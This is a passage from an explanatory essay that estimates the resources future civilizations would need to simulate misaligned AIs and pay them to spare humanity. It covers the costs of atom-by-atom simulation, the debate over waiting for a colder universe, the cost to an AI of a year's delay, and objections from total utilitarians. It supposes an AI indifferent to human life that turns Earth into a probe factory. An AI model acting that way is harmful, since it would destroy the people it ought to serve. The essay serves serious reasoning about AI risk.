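This balance changes if the simulator has to compute much more than minds. The next table repeats the calculation for three cases in which each run uses more resources. In the first, each run uses up a planet. The second uses the earlier estimate for following every atom on Earth for a year, which would take the energy from converting the entire mass of about 450 Suns, with the computer running at 2.7 kelvin. The third uses Vazza's low-resolution Earth with his longer time step and his power figure corrected to between 10^54 and 10^56 watts.

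| Cost of one run | 81 runs (w = 10 percent) | 9 × 10^9 runs (w = one in a billion) | 3.4 × 10^23 runs (w = 2^-75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planet | 81 planets | 9 billion planets | 8 times the planetary matter in reach |
| 450 Suns | 37,000 Suns | 4 × 10^12 Suns | 1.6 million times the stars in reach |
| 2 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 Suns | 0.015 to 1.5 percent of the stars in reach | 17,000 to 1.7 million times the stars in reach | At least 6 × 10^17 times the stars in reach |

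If each run uses up a planet and the AI also loses a planet, the runs always use up nine times as many planets as the minimum payment, because the number of runs and the minimum payment both rise in proportion to (1 − w)/w. If the simulator pays ten planets per run, as Matolcsi proposes, the payments total ten times what the runs use up.

A run that follows every atom takes 450 Suns, the mass of about 150 million Earths, which is far more than ten planets. But if the AI loses a year's expansion, the payments again exceed the resources used for the runs. At w = 10 percent, the payments come to 1.8 billionths of the reachable universe, or about 170 billion Suns, more than four million times what the 81 atom-by-atom runs use.

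With the corrected figures for Vazza's longer time step, running the simulations takes more resources than compensating the AI for a year. A civilization would still have enough resources for 81 runs, but not for nine billion. With his published figures for the longer step, which are probably too low, a run would need the equivalent of two Suns at most. With his shortest time step, a one-year run would need between 3,000 and 300,000 times the 10^70 joules in the reachable universe.

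All these figures assume that the simulator can convert matter entirely into energy. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent. If the simulator used black holes, a 450-Sun run would consume about 8,000 Suns, and 81 such runs would consume about 650,000, which is still a negligible part of the reachable universe's resources.

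### Whether to wait for a colder universe

Landauer's limit falls with temperature, and the radiation left over from the big bang is cooling as space expands. Sandberg and colleagues therefore argue that a civilization that wants as much computation as possible should save its energy and wait. In about 1.4 trillion years, the background will reach its lowest temperature, around 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, and each joule would then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it does now. By their calculation, the mass-energy of the Earth alone could power more computation at that point than the observable universe could today.

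They don't expect a civilization to achieve the full gain. A computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies, working near the lowest temperature, would take about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Below about 10^-8 kelvin, colder surroundings also stop making stored bits more reliable, because quantum effects cause most of the errors. The cosmic background will cool to 10^-8 kelvin in about 270 billion years, and erasing a bit would then take about 270 million times less energy than at 2.7 kelvin.

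Even that smaller gain would reduce the mass used by an atom-by-atom run from 450 Suns today to about half the mass of the Earth. The 3.4 × 10^23 runs for w = 2^-75 would then use less than 1 percent of the stars in reach, instead of needing 1.6 million times as many stars as are in reach. By that time, groups of galaxies will have drifted permanently out of contact, but each group could carry out its own runs because they don't need to exchange results.

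Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a civilization does not have to wait. When a computer erases a random bit, the disorder in its memory has to move somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assume that it goes into the background radiation as heat, which is why the temperature of the radiation matters so much. Today's universe has many other places where the disorder can go.

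An engine that runs on heat flowing from a hotter object to a colder one can power a machine that erases bits and moves their disorder into the colder object. It can continue until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the objects were from equilibrium at the start. The background radiation does not affect this number, so it is the same whether the engine runs now or in a trillion years.

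Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization loses nothing by computing early, as long as it keeps the resulting disorder in matter it controls. Waiting helps only after the civilization has taken over all the matter it can reach and brought that matter to a single temperature. In their model, the number of further erasures it can perform is then inversely proportional to the final background temperature, much as Sandberg and colleagues claim. Bennett and colleagues doubt that even this gain would survive in a more realistic model of the expanding universe.

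The dispute matters little if the simulator only has to compute minds, because the runs already use a tiny share of the available resources. If it has to follow every atom, its ability to complete a very large number of runs may depend on whether its machines can use the extra computation available later in the universe's history. According to Bennett and colleagues, it could do its first runs immediately without losing that extra computation.

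### The cost of delay

When the AI loses a year, nearly all of the total cost is compensation for that loss, so the total depends heavily on whether an AI would really lose that much. An AI that didn't care about human life might turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes. Leaving the planet habitable would slow the production of probes, and Ord calculates that about three galaxies move out of reach every year.

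Matolcsi doubts that many AIs would mind. Before launching probes it might lose control of, a sensible AI would need time to make sure its successors will share its goals. It could also build its factories on Mars. Some AIs might care very little about the most distant stars.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) similarly thinks humanity should consider the share of the reachable universe it loses by waiting, rather than the number of galaxies. It would lose only about 0.02 percent by waiting a million years, and about 2 percent by waiting 100 million. By the same reasoning, an AI should welcome a year's delay if the extra time raised its chance of success by more than one part in 5 billion.

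Competition with aliens could increase the resources an AI loses by delaying. Matolcsi estimates that if the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away, a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the resources it could otherwise reach. At w = 10 percent, the reward to the AI would then have to exceed nine parts in 100 million, or just under one part in ten million. Matolcsi thinks enough people want to save their friends and families to raise that share "quite easily".

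Greenblatt's figure of one part in 100 million is for *expected* resources, meaning the total payment multiplied by the chance that someone is there to make it. If that chance, w, is 10 percent, the actual payment is one part in ten million. This would compensate an AI for about 55 years of delay if there are no aliens nearby, but for only about one year under Matolcsi's estimate with aliens.

### The lowest chance of success that survivors could afford

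The most the survivors can give is their whole reachable universe. If the AI gives up a share C of a reachable universe, even that is enough only if w is at least about C. If the survivors will give only one part in ten million, w has to be up to ten million times higher.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the reachable universe | Lowest w if the survivors pay everything | Lowest w if they pay one part in ten million |
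|---|---|---|---|
| One planet | 1 in 4.5 × 10^22, counting planetary matter | 2^-75 | 2^-52 |
| One year, no aliens | 1 in 5 billion | 2^-32 | 1 in 500 |
| One year, aliens 100 million light years away | 1 in 100 million | About 2^-27 | 1 in 11 |

Soares chose 2^-75 as roughly the point at which the survivors could no longer buy the losers a single star. Each coin flip doubles the price, so after 75 flips one star costs 3.8 × 10^22 stars. With Ord's range of 10^21 to 10^23 stars, the survivors could then buy between about 1/40 of a star and 2.5 stars with everything they own, so the threshold falls between 70 and 76 flips.

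Soares used the same method to argue that humanity's more distant cousins would struggle to help. If one in a billion of their branches survived, that would account for 30 flips, and his estimate of at least 50 bits of excess entropy would bring the total to at least 80, past the threshold. He withdrew the entropy argument, which leaves only the 30 flips. At that level, the cousins could easily secure a planet, but a year's delay would take about a fifth of the universe.

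So the amount the AI gives up matters more than the exact number of stars. Compensating it for a planet is possible even if the chance of success is astronomically small, but compensating it for a year's delay becomes difficult at much higher chances. In the discussion with Soares, Matolcsi acknowledged that trading for human survival becomes "rough" if only one branch in a billion succeeds and sparing people delays the AI by a year.

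Bushnaq thinks humanity's share of a settlement is proportional to its chance of winning. If he is right, survivors with too little to offer might still get a smaller concession. The concession might preserve humanity for a billion years, a year or only an hour, and he knew of no reason to expect any one of these.

### What else the resources could do

Giving planets to an AI that wants paperclips can be a poor use of resources even if the survivors can spare them, because those planets could have supported happy people instead. Soares thought the survivors might therefore decline to hand them over. He also guessed that one large flourishing universe would be more than twice as good as two half-sized ones, in which case dividing resources between branches would waste some of their value.

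Matolcsi accepts that the deal is bad for a total utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest sum of well-being. At the minimum payment for one planet, with w = 10 percent, the one civilization in ten that succeeds gives up nine planets and the other nine civilizations each keep one, so as many planets are given up as saved. Under his offer of ten planets for each of 81 runs, the successful civilization would give up 810 planets, or 90 for every one saved.

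The objection is stronger if the AI's real loss is a year's delay. The survivors would then give up resources worth about three galaxies for every Earth saved. Those galaxies would only compensate the AI for its loss, and nobody else would benefit from them. A total utilitarian would have little reason to accept this trade, but someone who mainly wanted to keep existing people alive might still think it worthwhile.

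Matolcsi answers that the whole civilization doesn't have to agree. Many people believe that saving the Earth in other branches is worth a few planets, and they could contribute from their own share without the consent of the total utilitarians. If 8 billion people divided the reachable universe equally, each would own about 5.6 trillion Earth masses of planetary matter, so any one of them could easily give up nine planets. To compensate an AI for a year's delay at w = 10 percent with no aliens, it would be enough for one person in every million to give up about 0.2 percent of what they owned.

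If w is one in a billion, a minority that small couldn't pay for the year, because it would cost everything that 1.6 billion people own.

Humanity will hand over even a small share of its resources only if people still want to after the danger has passed. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his future wealth on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would honour a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on toys. The commenter answered that the comparison fails for future utilitarians. An extra dollar matters little to someone already rich, but a utilitarian could turn every extra planet into more of what they value, so giving up even a hundred-millionth of their resources would be a real sacrifice.

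Matolcsi's plan therefore requires that people in the future still disagree about values and control some resources of their own. If everyone came to share total utilitarian values, or if a central authority decided how to use every planet, there might be no minority able to devote resources to the simulations.
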